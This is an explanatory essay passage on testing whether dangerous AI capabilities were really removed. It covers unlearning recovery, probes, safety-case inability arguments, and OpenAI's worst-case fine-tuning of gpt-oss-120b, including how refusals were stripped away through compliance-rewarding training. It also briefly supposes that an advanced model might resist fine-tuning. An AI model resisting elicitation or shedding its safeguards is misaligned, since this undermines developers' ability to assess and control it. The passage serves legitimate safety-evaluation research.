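A score well below guessing usually means that the model isn't attempting the task. If the dental product got 3% on four-option questions, it would probably be printing billing codes where the test expects a letter. The insurer could first train it to answer geography questions with letters, then test it on chemistry. Donoway and colleagues describe learning a format as a short early phase, separate from acquiring a capability, so a steep rise over the first few examples may only show that the model has learned the format. But if its score on held-out chemistry questions jumps after practice on geography alone, the model already had the chemistry knowledge and was giving its answers in the wrong format. When answers are open-ended, automatic judges can also misread a fine-tuned model's replies.

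The opposite mistake is to count reteaching as recovery. The usual sign of reteaching is that a control improves along with the specialised model. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour it could not have produced before. Some of Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks used biology papers from the same collection used for the unlearning, so they may have retaught the model a little. Reteaching probably explains only a small part of the recovery, because 16 training steps were enough to undo the leading unlearning methods.

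A probe that has learned the task itself can lead to a similar mistake. The sign of this is that the probe does just as well on the control's activations. Probes can also miss knowledge that a model still has. Deeb and Roger note that they do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, although jailbreaks can still extract the information. This is probably because a probe is given only the activations for a particular prompt, while the knowledge is stored in the weights.

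*Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) proposes a quicker test than retraining. It counts forgetting as real if the activations for the old task have moved by more than 0.3 on the paper's scale. That threshold comes from the paper's experiments, and even by the paper's own figures, the full detection system gets roughly one case in ten wrong. An insurer shouldn't rely on the threshold in place of retraining.

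If retraining stops too early, the model's score may still be rising, so it is useful to measure it at more than one point. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which reports one of the better results for deliberate removal, provides an example. After a model had unlearned facts about five topics, the researchers retrained it on two of them and tested it on 60 questions about the other three. It got three right after 200 steps, eight after 600 and nine after 1,000. The score seems to be levelling off at a low level, as it would if the knowledge had been removed. With only 60 questions, though, the margin of error on the last score is about nine percentage points either way. A control would also help to show whether those nine correct answers came from remaining knowledge or new guesses.

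### Inability arguments in safety cases

Some researchers want AI developers to present such evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. A safety case for the dental product as a web form that clerks fill in would not cover the same model on a fine-tuning service, because the operating environment would be different.

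*Safety Cases* (2024) illustrates the possible arguments with a robber who will not steal a diamond, either because he is an infant (an inability argument) or because he is in jail (a control argument). If the dental product can still do chemistry but answers only with codes, or if a filter blocks its answers, the insurer has at best a control argument. An inability argument has to hold with every restriction removed, and it requires that the system be unable to complete a set of test tasks "even after being fine-tuned to do so". This is the third claim above, and the part of it that needs defending is the fine-tuning budget.

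The same paper lists several ways in which fine-tuning could miss a capability. The training might go wrong, the examples might be too few or too alike, or the model might be able to do the task by a different method from the one in the examples. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training, though this is speculative. *Safety Cases* therefore recommends showing a margin of safety, for instance by testing easier versions of the task. A product that, after retraining, fails university chemistry but passes school chemistry has a narrower margin than one that fails both.

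*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. The top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The paper breaks this claim down into particular attackers and targets, then into test tasks, and finally into results. A claim at the lowest level is that the testers did not underestimate the system, and records of supervised fine-tuning are one form of evidence for it. How hard the testers must try depends on the attacker. For the most sophisticated attackers, testers should keep revising the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little improvement.

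The template also lists defeaters, which are reasons why a piece of evidence might not support its claim. For example, a government might have better training data than the testers, such as a private database of software flaws, and could use it to elicit more capability from the model. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the danger threshold low enough to allow for this. They also note that the safety case for an openly released model needs more foresight, because the developer cannot take the model offline if the argument later fails. *Safety Cases* predicts that inability arguments will stop working as models improve, because a model that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some of these dangerous capabilities.

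### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

In August 2025, OpenAI published a test of this kind for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and perhaps several million dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

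The researchers first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. This brought its refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero while preserving its general ability. This step has to come first because refusals can hide a capability. In one biology test, the released model scored zero on long written questions about making biological threats, but only because it refused every one. After fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

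For biology, Wallace and colleagues then trained the model to use a web browser and to answer questions from several specialist collections, including WMDP. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had improved. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had judged o3, one of its 2025 models, to be below its "High" risk level. The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. The two were about equal on average on tests run with SecureBio, an outside organisation.

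Training the model on 264 hacking puzzles achieved very little. Its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and every model scored zero on simulated networks unless it received hints. Most of the failures were unrelated to cybersecurity and happened because the model managed its time badly, misused tools or stopped too early.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI then released the model. The company was judging its own product, though few outsiders could have matched its training methods.

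The test can show what an attacker could reach within a budget, but not that the model lacks a capability. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with other capable models, not with a control that had never learned biology. Their one piece of evidence on removal was that OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text in several biology-related sets of gpt-oss's pretraining data, with no visible effect. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that reduction.

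Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. They used small datasets and simple tools, and they did not try further pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which would have been similar to how O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own filtered models.
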